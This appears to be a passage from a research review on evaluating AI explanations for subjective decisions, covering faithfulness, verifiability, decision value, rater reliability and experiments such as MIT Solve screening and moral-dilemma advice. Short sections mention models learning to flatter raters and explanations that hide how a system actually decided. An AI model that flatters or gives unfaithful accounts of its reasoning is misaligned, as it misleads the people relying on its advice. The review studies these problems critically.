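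Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. On the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so on only three of the other 24, and on those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also managed it, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but the list is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld compiled it to support their theory and decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

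They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. If someone guesses the answer to a puzzle and later finds a proof, the proof doesn't describe how that person reached the answer, but everyone else can still use it to check the answer.

Verifiability requires an answer that the reader can check for correctness. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, which do not. Choosing between the workshop and the lunch club is a judgmental task. Applied strictly, the definition gives every explanation of this advice the same score, because none could show that the workshop is the right choice.

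### Separating facts from values

Although the panel member can't verify the conclusion, she can verify much of what supports it. The costing contains an argument with two different kinds of premise:

1. With the free room, the workshop would serve 40 people and the lunch club 30, for the same money.
2. The panel should fund whichever project serves more people.
3. Therefore the panel should fund the workshop.

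Line 1 is a factual premise, which she can check by comparing it with the two applications and ringing the school. Line 2 is a value premise, which she can't confirm from any document, but she can decide whether she agrees with it. She can also see that line 3 follows from the other two. A researcher can therefore replace "can the reader verify the advice?" with three questions that make sense on a subjective task. Can the reader check the factual premises with reasonable effort? Is the value premise stated explicitly? Does the recommendation follow from the factual and value premises together?

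*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) separates the parts of a recommendation in a similar way. Its example is a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, will accept an SUV or a minivan, and would like low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car is an error whatever the parent's tastes, but choosing one suitable minivan over another may be a reasonable trade-off. The paper defines good advice as advice that satisfies the firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and makes a defensible trade-off among the remaining preferences. An evaluator can use the parent's stated requirements to identify some recommendations as wrong, as they would use a correct answer on an objective task, even though the requirements don't determine a single right car.

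Checking can still be hard. Hallak and colleagues examined 3,129 recommendations from seven models for people who had asked for a particular transmission or drivetrain. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 violated it. Most of the other 2,739 remained unsettled, partly because the evidence depended on the exact version of the car and the country. Since trained researchers with official records couldn't check most of the facts, a panel member with an evening to read two applications will not check all the facts she is given.

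A comparison also needs facts about both options. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest routes to all three would. The story contains no facts about the lunch club, so it fails as a comparison even if every word of it is true. True premises can also mislead less obviously. The costing compares both projects on price but leaves out loneliness, and checking its stated premises would not reveal the omission.

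Some premises mix fact and value. For example, "The lunch club is a luxury" contains both a claim about what its members could do without and a judgment about how much companionship should count. A researcher has to separate the two before scoring the premise, and two researchers may do so differently.

### Value for the decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as information and measure how much it could improve a decision. They start with the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. For a doctor considering a biopsy, the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. The payoff for a biopsy is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and the payoff for not doing one is somewhere in between.

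An ideal decision maker reads the explanation, updates the probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If *a* is an action, *s* a state, *u* the payoff and *z* the explanation, the value of the explanation on its own is:

value = E over z [ max over a of E[u(a, s) | z] ] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The first term is the average payoff of someone who can choose a different action after each possible explanation. The second is the payoff of someone who has to pick one action without reading anything.

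Suppose the panel member has not read the applications and wants to serve as many people as possible. The workshop can take 40 people if the school has offered a room, but only 20 if it has to pay rent. The lunch club takes 30 either way. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the school has offered a room. Without an explanation, the workshop would serve 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28 people on average, so she would choose the lunch club and serve 30. If the AI mentions the room only when the offer is real, she can choose the workshop in those cases and the lunch club in the rest, which serves 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 30 = 34 people on average. The explanation's value is the 4 extra people served. If the AI also mentions a free room in a third of the cases where there is none, that value falls to 2. The story has a value of 0 because an AI could tell it just as well whether or not the school had made the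 offer.

This calculation does not identify a correct project. Guo and colleagues require a true state of the world that is uncertain when the person decides. Here that state is the school's offer, which is a matter of fact, while the payoff reflects values. Researchers can often agree on a payoff for a medical task, but on a subjective task it has to come from the person.

The explanation's usefulness depends on how the panel member weighs the two groups. If she thinks a place for someone who lives alone is worth 1.5 places for teenagers, the lunch club counts as 45. It then beats the workshop even with the free room, so the explanation is useless to her because no news about the room could change her mind. The explanation is useful to her only if she sets that weight between two thirds and four thirds. Two people could therefore both be right when they disagree about how useful the same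 true explanation is.

Researchers who don't know a person's payoff can repeat the calculation for a range of payoffs, as Guo and colleagues propose. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests that a speaker who doesn't know which decision the listener faces can weight each possible decision by its probability. A more direct method is to ask people for their criteria before they see any advice, but many will not have a number for how much a teenager's afternoon matters compared with a widower's lunch.

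The formula also assumes ideal use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misread AI recommendations or give them too much or too little weight. Guo and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the behavioural value, as the average payoff of real people who get the explanation minus that of people who don't. This value can be negative, and it can also be positive for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that they reanalysed, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

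How useful an explanation is also depends on what the person already knows. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision maker who has the full input and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Explanations help people because people miss things that an ideal decision maker would not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures the value of information beyond what a person's decisions already reflect. A panel member who has studied both applications learns nothing from the costing. If she was about to defer to the AI against her own judgment, the disclosure could be the most useful of the three, because it gives her grounds to ignore the recommendation. Guo and colleagues similarly argue, against Fok and Weld, that information about a model's reliability can improve a decision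 without helping anyone verify the answer.

### Agreement with a reference answer

Researchers can also compare advice with what an expert or an online community recommended. This requires only the reference recommendations and gives a score even when no correct answer exists, but the score is hard to interpret. In the product study by Hallak and colleagues, between 14.7% and 27.4% of the models' recommendations matched a product named in Reddit replies to the same request, depending on the model and the type of product. Those replies could include products that a commenter had warned against. Several products may also suit the same person. When someone asks for a "large and cheap" car, the community may recommend a larger one and the model a cheaper one, without either being wrong.

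Hallak and colleagues then showed each of six models its own car recommendation beside one from the community, without saying where either came from. The models preferred the community's choice in both orders of presentation in only 1.9% to 6.5% of the trials. This shows that the models do not treat a mismatch with the reference as an error, but not that they gave better advice, because each was judging its own pick.

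The story, the costing and the disclosure all support the workshop, so a reference explanation can distinguish between them but a reference choice can't. Suppose an experienced grants officer recommended the workshop because it would give teenagers confidence and somewhere to go. The story would match that explanation best. The costing would match best if the reference explanation came from a colleague who was more concerned with the budget.

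Helzner (2026) faced the same difficulty with insurance claims in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. An answer key would have required asking experts about every decision, and would have depended on which experts took part. Helzner instead measured how closely a decision maker's choices follow a stated standard, which was to choose the option with the highest expected utility given one's own beliefs and values. Someone can meet this standard fully and still disagree with the experts. Researchers can check explanations in a similar way, by testing whether the AI applies the value premise in the costing to other pairs of projects or drops it whenever it favours the project the AI doesn't recommend.

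### How the rankings disagree

The scores below are judgments about invented explanations, and the row on persuasiveness is a guess that an experiment could overturn.

| Definition | Story | Costing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Low | Low | High |
| Persuasiveness (and effectiveness) | High | Medium | Low |
| Cogency | Medium | High | Low |
| Reasonableness | Low | Medium | Low |
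| Verifiability of the advice | None | None | None |
| Verifiability of the factual premises | Low | High | Medium |
| Decision value, applications unread | 0 | 4 people | 0 |
| Decision value, applications read but about to defer | None | None | Possibly high |
| Agreement with the officer's choice | Full | Full | Full |
| Agreement with the officer's reasons | High | Low | Low |

Each explanation is the best by at least one definition. The costing does well by most definitions, but it would count as a weak explanation in an experiment where quality meant faithfulness.

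### Matching the definition to the purpose

An auditor who wants to know whether the system favours applications with fashionable phrases needs to measure faithfulness. The costing would mislead that auditor by hiding the problem. Someone designing a tool for the panel should measure decision value against criteria that the members state in advance. If the members can't put numbers on their criteria, checkable factual premises are a reasonable substitute. Reference answers suit questions that many informed people have answered, and even then a researcher should accept any defensible answer among them, not only the most popular.

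A study of overreliance has to define explanation quality separately from persuasiveness and measure persuasiveness as an outcome. If researchers define weak explanations as unpersuasive ones, people will follow them less often by definition. Faithfulness avoids this circularity, but readers can't see it. A system that had weighed the costs and one that hadn't could produce the same costing word for word, so readers couldn't learn from the text to tell the faithful version from the unfaithful one.

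Cogency and verifiable factual premises are better candidates for defining explanation quality. Readers can detect failures of both in the explanation itself or in documents they already have, and a researcher can score both without deciding which project deserves the money. An attendance figure that is false, or true but irrelevant, is a flaw whichever project it supports.

Cogency and verifiability can still conflict. A cogent argument may rest on expert testimony that the reader can't check, while the number of times an application mentions young people is easy to check but proves nothing. People who learn to reject claims they can't verify may therefore ignore good expert advice, but if they learn to look only for relevance, they may accept an invented figure because it would matter if it were true.

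## Rating explanations and checking the ratings

The same definition of explanation quality can be applied in different ways. To measure cogency, for example, a researcher could ask raters to score each explanation from 1 to 7, pick the better of two, or answer a yes-or-no question about each premise. An explanation can do well by one method and badly by another.

Two recent studies used quite different methods. Kumar and colleagues showed each of 161 raters two posts by people struggling with self-discipline. For each post, raters read two replies from Reddit users and two from AI models, in random order and without knowing the sources. They scored every reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on six statements, such as "The response is likely to be effective." They also wrote down one thing they would change. Then they ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness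 and then by how much good they would do if the person followed them for several months.

The rating study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* used only rankings. Twelve members of the public each judged explanations for ten factual claims. For each one, they saw the claim, two pieces of evidence, an AI system's verdict and stated certainty, and then three explanations of why the system was or wasn't certain. They ranked the explanations for helpfulness, coverage of the important points, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality.

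### Scales and comparisons

With a scale, raters can report that every explanation is bad, which a ranking doesn't allow. But one rater's 5 may be another's 3. Examples at the ends of the scale can reduce this problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had researchers score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5, where 1 meant comparable to a typical language model's output and 5 to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher.

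Scores also depend on the other replies the rater has just read. Kumar and colleagues ran a second study in which all four replies were improved versions of earlier ones. They warn against comparing its scores with those from the first study, where GPT-4o's replies may have looked especially good beside weaker Reddit comments.

Asking raters to compare explanations avoids disagreements about what a 5 means, but the results need to be checked against chance. The thesis on varied explanations compared an ordinary prompt with two versions of a new method, CLUE. It reports that raters ranked a CLUE explanation first 67–78% of the time, about twice as often as the ordinary one. Since two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random rankings would put one of them first about 67% of the time. The share for overall quality was 67.8%, so raters had almost no preference. Their preference for CLUE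 was a little clearer on non-redundancy (76.2%).

### One score or several

Rating an explanation on separate criteria can show why it scored badly, but not how much each criterion should count. In Kumar and colleagues' second study, 49 raters judged Reddit comments and GPT-4o replies that a language model had edited. The GPT-4o replies generally still scored higher on the six individual statements. But a group of edited Reddit comments ranked first for overall effectiveness, while edited GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The raters may have weighted the six statements unequally, or cared about something the statements didn't cover.

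An overall score includes whatever the rater cares about but doesn't show whether that was logic or tone, so it makes sense for a rating form to include separate scores for such qualities as well. Even then, raters who like an explanation may rate it higher on everything, which could be one reason experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness were so closely correlated in the work by Wachsmuth and colleagues.

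The questions also need testing. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) wanted to measure how predictable a system feels to its users. They wrote 60 candidate statements, cut them to six through expert review and interviews, and checked with 200 people that the answers were consistent with each other. They point out that a single improvised question can't be checked this way because there are no other answers to correlate it with. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate their six statements this way.

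### Who rates, and what they know

Experts are more likely to spot some flaws. A grants officer might notice that the costing's £300 a head leaves out insurance, while most people would not. Lay raters are more useful for testing whether ordinary readers can see a flaw at all. But "expert" is a loose term. Kumar and colleagues used it for their teachers, coaches and other raters, but conceded that these people may not technically be experts. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

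Raters may also be biased if they know which option an explanation favours. The thesis on varied explanations left the AI's verdict visible and told raters that their own agreement with the claim didn't matter. This instruction is easy to add, but raters may not be able to follow it. Hiding which option an explanation favours is often impossible, because even without the project names, anyone reading "£300 a head against £400" can guess which project the costing supports. A researcher can hide the recommendation while raters check the factual premises, but raters need to see it to judge whether the premises support it.

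When raters score cogency, measuring their bias is more practical than hiding which project an explanation favors. Raters could first say which project they prefer and then score explanations for both. The researcher can then check whether raters give higher scores to explanations that favor the project they prefer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters sort 100 explanations into strong and weak and agree on 70. This sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on many of them by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

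kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater calls half the explanations strong, two people guessing at those rates would both say "strong" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "weak" another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, meaning the raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. A negative kappa means raters agree less often than chance would predict.

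Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common. If both raters call 90 of the 100 explanations strong, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 82 explanations, their kappa is 0, even though they agree more often than the first pair. A researcher who reports only the percentage can make poor raters look good by including very few weak explanations.

Numerical scores need a different measure, such as the intraclass correlation (ICC). The version that measures consistency is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts, ignoring how harsh each rater is overall. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 20 young adults do several tasks with and without Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Three members of the research team graded the resulting event plans, personal reflections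 and short poems from 1 to 5 for breadth and from 1 to 5 for depth.

| Task | ICC for the average of three graders | 95% confidence interval | Implied ICC for one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event plans | 0.817 | 0.69–0.90 | 0.60 |
| Personal reflections | 0.751 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.50 |
| Poems | 0.652 | 0.42–0.80 | 0.38 |

The last column applies a standard conversion, ICC / (3 − 2 × ICC), because the published figures overstate how reliable one grader is. Averaging three people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks. The results are weak evidence for Russell and colleagues' interpretation that graders agree less on more subjective tasks. The intervals overlap, and the graders agreed more on the reflections than on the poems, even though Russell and colleagues had designed the reflections to be the most subjective task. Breadth and depth may also be awkward criteria for a poem of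 10 to 15 lines.

Agreement about explanations can be far lower. The thesis on varied explanations measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The 20 values, one for each criterion in each of four sets of ratings, ranged from 0.002 to 0.494, and 18 were below 0.16. The other two, for coverage and consistency, came from the same set. The thesis attributes the low agreement to the complexity of the task and individual differences. When raters agree this little, their average ranking is almost no help in predicting which explanation another reader would prefer.

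Baig and colleagues found that expert raters also disagreed. When their researchers first judged the proposals alone, any two of them preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.06.

### Error or a difference in values

Low agreement can mean that raters made mistakes, wanted different things, or both. For example, a rater who says the school never offered the workshop a room has misread the application. A rater who calls the costing weak because loneliness matters more than headcount has understood it but disagrees with the value judgment behind it.

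Discussion can separate the two, since people usually correct a misreading once someone points it out. Baig and colleagues had their researchers discuss disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They compared the revised preferences with those of researchers outside the pair, which is a good precaution because one member of a pair may simply have persuaded the other. Where researchers reported strong confidence, agreement with outsiders rose from 59% to 68%, but across all judgments it fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only where researchers were sure of their view, which was the case for fewer than a fifth of the revised judgments. In the other cases, the researchers either had little basis for a preference or disagreed about what makes research worth doing.

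Repeating the ratings would help to show why raters disagree. If a rater scores the same explanations a few weeks later, without seeing her earlier scores, and contradicts herself, her first scores contained a lot of noise. If her scores are stable but differ from everyone else's, she probably applies a different standard. It would also help to ask raters about their priorities beforehand. If those who care most about reaching many people rate the costing highly and those who care most about need do not, the disagreement follows their values and more training won't remove it.

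For factual premises, researchers should publish the agreement between raters before any correction, settle disputes by checking the documents, and state how many ratings changed. When the remaining differences look random, researchers can reasonably average several raters' scores, as long as they also report the reliability of that average.

Averaging makes less sense when raters disagree because their values differ. Suppose six of ten raters give the costing a 6 out of 7, and the other four give it a 2. The mean of 4.4 suggests a mediocre explanation, although no rater thought it was mediocre. It would be more accurate to report both groups and what distinguishes them, for example by saying that the explanation is strong for readers who want to reach as many people as possible.

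Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding disputed items. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time, a kappa of 0.54. This filter suits a test of whether AI models can recognise clear differences in quality, but it would suit a study of what people think of explanations in general poorly, because it removes the cases they disagree on.

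### How ratings mislead

Even raters who agree with each other may be responding to something other than an explanation's quality, such as whether they share its conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that James Druckman and colleagues published in 2013, in which people rated the strength of arguments about oil drilling and a US immigration bill. Participants' ratings moved towards their own party's side only when the experimenters presented the issue as one that polarised the parties. The same argument could therefore seem stronger or weaker because of information that had no bearing on its logic.

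Raters can prefer one option even in a non-political task, such as choosing which of two projects to fund. If they give higher ratings to arguments for the project they prefer, the explanations labelled "weak" may be mostly arguments for the less popular project. A researcher can catch this by checking that strong and weak explanations are spread evenly across both projects.

The evidence that flattery raises quality ratings is less direct. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which human raters preferred responses that matched their own views, which may partly explain why models trained on such ratings learn to flatter. In their own study, GPT-4o seemed more sycophantic than GPT-5 and scored higher. Flattery could explain the difference, but so could better advice. The raters were also reading replies to strangers, and flattery may sway its recipient much more than a third party,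 so a proper test would need ratings from the people being flattered.

Length may also have affected the ratings. The original Reddit comments in Kumar and colleagues' second study averaged 113 words. A language model working alone expanded them to an average of 317 words, and these versions ranked first for overall effectiveness. When the model followed suggestions from the earlier raters, the comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may well have contained better advice, but Kumar and colleagues deliberately did not equalise the lengths, so it is impossible to tell how much of the preference was due to length.

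People can also prefer an aid that helps them less. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the classic demonstration, used photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates with known fat content (an inductive explanation) or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised (a deductive one).

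In one experiment, participants had to predict what the AI would decide, a proxy task that researchers often use because it is easier to run than a real decision. They preferred and trusted the inductive explanations. In a second experiment, participants judged the plates themselves with the AI's help. They preferred and trusted the deductive explanations, so the proxy task had not correctly predicted what people would prefer in a real decision. But they were better at noticing the AI's errors with the inductive explanations, so their preference did not match what helped them.

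Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task makes people study explanations they might otherwise skim. A rating form has the same effect. Someone who has to score the costing on six statements will probably read it more carefully than a panel member who is in a hurry to finish. Buçinca and colleagues noticed a similar problem with asking people to think aloud while deciding, which may have led them to put in more effort than usual.

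More recent studies also found that people's feelings about a system did not match their performance with it. In Russell and colleagues' study, participants rated their enjoyment of writing poems 1.8 points higher with Copilot, on a scale from 0 to 10, and found the writing less work. Graders saw no measurable improvement in the poems, but their grades were so inconsistent that they could have missed a small one. Schuff and colleagues found that explanations changed how predictable a system felt but not how well people predicted its behaviour. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it less well.

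In each of these studies, researchers could compare the ratings with some measure of performance. Subjective tasks often have no such measure, so misleading ratings are harder to detect. A partial remedy is to plant a false figure in some explanations and count how many raters notice it. If most miss it and still call the explanation well supported, there is little reason to trust their other scores.

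### Models as raters

An AI model can rate thousands of explanations in the time a person takes to read a few, but its ratings may not match those of careful people. *TASTE*, published in August 2026, tests whether they do, using a task with no answer key. Models see two research proposals and predict which one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested. It was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The weakest model scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Claude Fable 5's result was only just distinguishable from guessing, and all the other models scored within the guessing range.

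Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the direct effect, but the models most affected by order still tended to do worse. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences did not reliably help, partly because the models picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

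A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave the researchers too little time, about ten minutes per proposal, and the models too few resources, since they used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure is correct: the researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 to discuss them. With more time, they might have judged the proposals better, and a model could conceivably agree with those judgments more often. But Claude Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently when it could reason for longer.

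Judging a research proposal is also harder than checking a single premise. To build its explanations, the thesis on varied explanations used GPT-4o to decide whether pairs of phrases from a claim and its evidence agreed, disagreed or were unrelated. In a manual check of 150 pairs, 129 of the labels (86%) were correct. In more than half of the errors, GPT-4o labelled phrases that agreed as unrelated, typically because one phrase was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D". A model might therefore be useful for a first check of whether the costing's figures match the applications, even if it can't be trusted to decide which explanation is best.

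Matching human ratings is not always the right goal either. Pate and colleagues asked ten models, many of them small or old, to rate the arguments from the political experiments. The models' ratings correlated at best moderately with people's in one experiment, and weakly and not significantly in another. Pate and colleagues conclude that models do not assess arguments as people do. But party cues had shifted the human ratings, so a model that rated the arguments alone would also have matched them poorly.

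## How explanations change choices on subjective tasks

Ratings measure what people think of an explanation, which can differ from how it affects their choices. Measuring that effect requires giving some people the advice alone and others the same advice with reasons. In the judgment-calls trial, the agent argued for its lean with every analyst, so nobody knows how much of the 72-point flip rate came from the arguments. An experiment on screening funding applications did compare advice with and without reasons.

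### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. Its staff screen out roughly half of the applications to its yearly competitions before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals picked at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Of these screeners, 72 were staff, judges or other affiliates of the programme, and 156 were students. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

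To pass, a proposal had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, depend on technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The programme's staff considered the first and last of these five criteria subjective and the other three factual. OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed every proposal on each criterion and wrote a rationale of around 200 words. It recommended passing 20 proposals, rejecting 11 on factual grounds and 17 on subjective grounds.

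Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's verdicts, or with the verdicts and rationales. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. The condition without AI let Lane and colleagues see what people would have chosen without advice, which can't be determined from a flip rate. Unaided screeners agreed with the AI's verdict 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with the verdicts alone and 75% with the verdicts and rationales.

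The reasons seem almost irrelevant in these totals, but not when the AI's recommendations are separated by type:

| AI's recommendation | Agreement without AI | With verdicts | With verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective grounds (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The AI's reasons made no measurable difference to passes or factual rejections. On subjective rejections, they added about 12 percentage points to the 20 added by the verdicts alone (p = 0.006), so most of the AI's influence still did not depend on its reasons. The students and the programme's own screeners responded to these rejections similarly. The estimate of the extra effect is based on only 17 proposals, but it hardly changed when Lane and colleagues adjusted for differences between proposals and between screeners.

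The AI pushed people towards rejection because the researchers had made it strict. They told GPT-4 to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, and they counted a criterion as met only if the model gave it a probability of at least 75%. Unaided screeners passed 68% of proposals. Screeners shown the AI's verdicts passed 62%, and those shown its reasons passed 57%.

Screeners spent about the same time on each proposal in all three conditions, so anyone who read the rationales had less time for the application. The time limit may therefore have increased the rationales' influence. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that a 30-second limit lowered people's final accuracy when they judged hotel reviews with AI advice. A funding panel with an evening to review two applications might check the advice more carefully and defer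 to it less.

### When a rejection counts as a mistake

In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with ratings from MIT Solve judges, each of whom scored six of the 48 proposals. When people screened alone, the proposals they passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than the ones they rejected. This gap grew to 0.37 points with the AI's verdicts alone and 0.31 with verdicts and reasons, so both kinds of help improved the selection by the judges' standards. They conclude that the verdicts worked better without reasons, but the difference between the two gaps is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, and the screeners with reasons did slightly better on feasibility.

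A 2026 version of the paper instead compares screeners' decisions with the verdicts of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Seeing the AI's verdicts alone brought screeners closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed the improvement. Screeners who saw reasons passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected (false positives), but rejected more that the experts would have passed (false negatives). Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that the researchers think reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which someone ignores a bad recommendation.

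Neither account gives the error rates, and a drop in false positives with a rise in false negatives is not enough to show that people became worse judges. Someone who rejected a few extra proposals at random would produce the same pattern. The finding that reasons cancelled the overall improvement is stronger evidence, but it depends on what the experts count as a mistake.

Suppose explanations make screeners reject 10 more proposals out of 100, and these 10 are a random sample. If the experts would have passed 70 of the 100, about 7 of the extra rejections are mistakes. If a stricter panel would have passed only 30, about 3 are mistakes, and the same explanations appear to help. Random disagreement among experts would make the comparison between conditions less precise without favouring any of them, but a lenient panel will make anything that increases rejections look harmful.

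How lenient the panel should be depends partly on the programme's purpose. MIT Solve wanted to cut more than half of the entries because it couldn't review them all, and the unaided screeners cut less than a third. Interviews with staff suggested that people give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it. Passing a weak proposal wastes reviewers' time, whereas rejecting a good one by mistake ends the applicant's chances. How much extra reviewing is justified to prevent one mistaken rejection is a value judgment, and anyone who counts both errors equally makes that judgment without discussing it.

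Expert verdicts can also change. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 decisions that the programme's AI tool made in a later competition. People disagreed with 10 of them, but the AI had rejected a proposal that people had passed in only two of those cases. Staff reviewed those two again and decided that the AI had been right about one. They still considered the other rejection a mistake, but agreed that the proposal would not have reached the semi-final.

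The audit also checked the AI's reasons separately from its decisions. Among proposals that both people and the AI rejected, reviewers thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons for rejection was incorrect 53% of the time. Most of these errors concerned how well the idea fitted the competition or how it used technology. A measure based only on decisions would count all of these rejections as correct, even though an applicant could fairly object to the reasons. In the original experiment, "wrong" is best read as "contrary to what these experts would have decided". That definition is useful to a programme that trusts its experts, but it doesn't establish that a rejected venture deserved funding.

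### Advice on moral dilemmas

There is no panel of experts whose judgment on moral dilemmas everyone would accept. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, so the researchers showed each participant one answer or the other. Participants' judgments moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

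In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), some participants got advice with an argument and others got only the advice. Both groups followed the advice about equally readily. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the result doesn't seem to reflect low expectations of a chatbot's reasoning. Krügel and colleagues concluded that people use advice to escape the dilemma.

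This conflicts with the screening experiment, where reasons had an effect of their own. The results may differ because a rationale for rejecting a health venture can point to a flaw that a screener would not have found in two and a half minutes, whereas people who read the trolley dilemma already know the case for each side from the dilemma itself.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had an AI argue against decisions people had already made. They recruited 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants rated whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person in two dilemmas, on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite side, read the argument aloud and judged again. GPT-4o had written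 the counterarguments in advance, each with five lines of argument and no appeals to emotion.

About a third of the participants crossed to the other side of the scale, 32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Older people crossed more often than younger people in both the switch dilemma (39% against 23%) and the footbridge dilemma (41% against 32%), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale, and older people moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. The effects of age and experience are hard to separate, however, because 84% of the younger group had used a chatbot before and only 12% of the older group had.

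The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, particularly on a scale with no midpoint, where a move from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counts as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded each person of their first answer before presenting the case against it, and participants may have taken this as a hint to reconsider. The one-third reversal rate is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the AI's effect. The experiment also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's arguments from the effect of its disagreement, because everyone received both.

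### Do people still distrust algorithms on subjective tasks?

These results seem surprising given the well-known finding of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), by Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, that people trusted algorithms less on tasks that seemed subjective. In Haduong and Smith's summary, people were more averse to an algorithm that predicted the results of speed dates than to one that predicted financial outcomes. Both predictions turn out right or wrong, so the aversion depended on how subjective the task seemed.

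On this account, the screeners should have resisted the AI most when it rejected proposals on subjective grounds. They did, relative to how many disagreed with the AI to begin with. Without AI, 76% of screeners passed the proposals that the AI rejected on subjective grounds, and 41% passed those that it rejected on factual grounds. The AI's verdicts alone raised agreement by similar amounts, about 20 percentage points on subjective rejections and 23 on factual ones, so they changed about 27% of the passes to rejections in the subjective cases and 56% in the factual ones. By this measure, unexplained advice was about half as likely to change a pass to a rejection on subjective matters, as Castelo and colleagues would predict.

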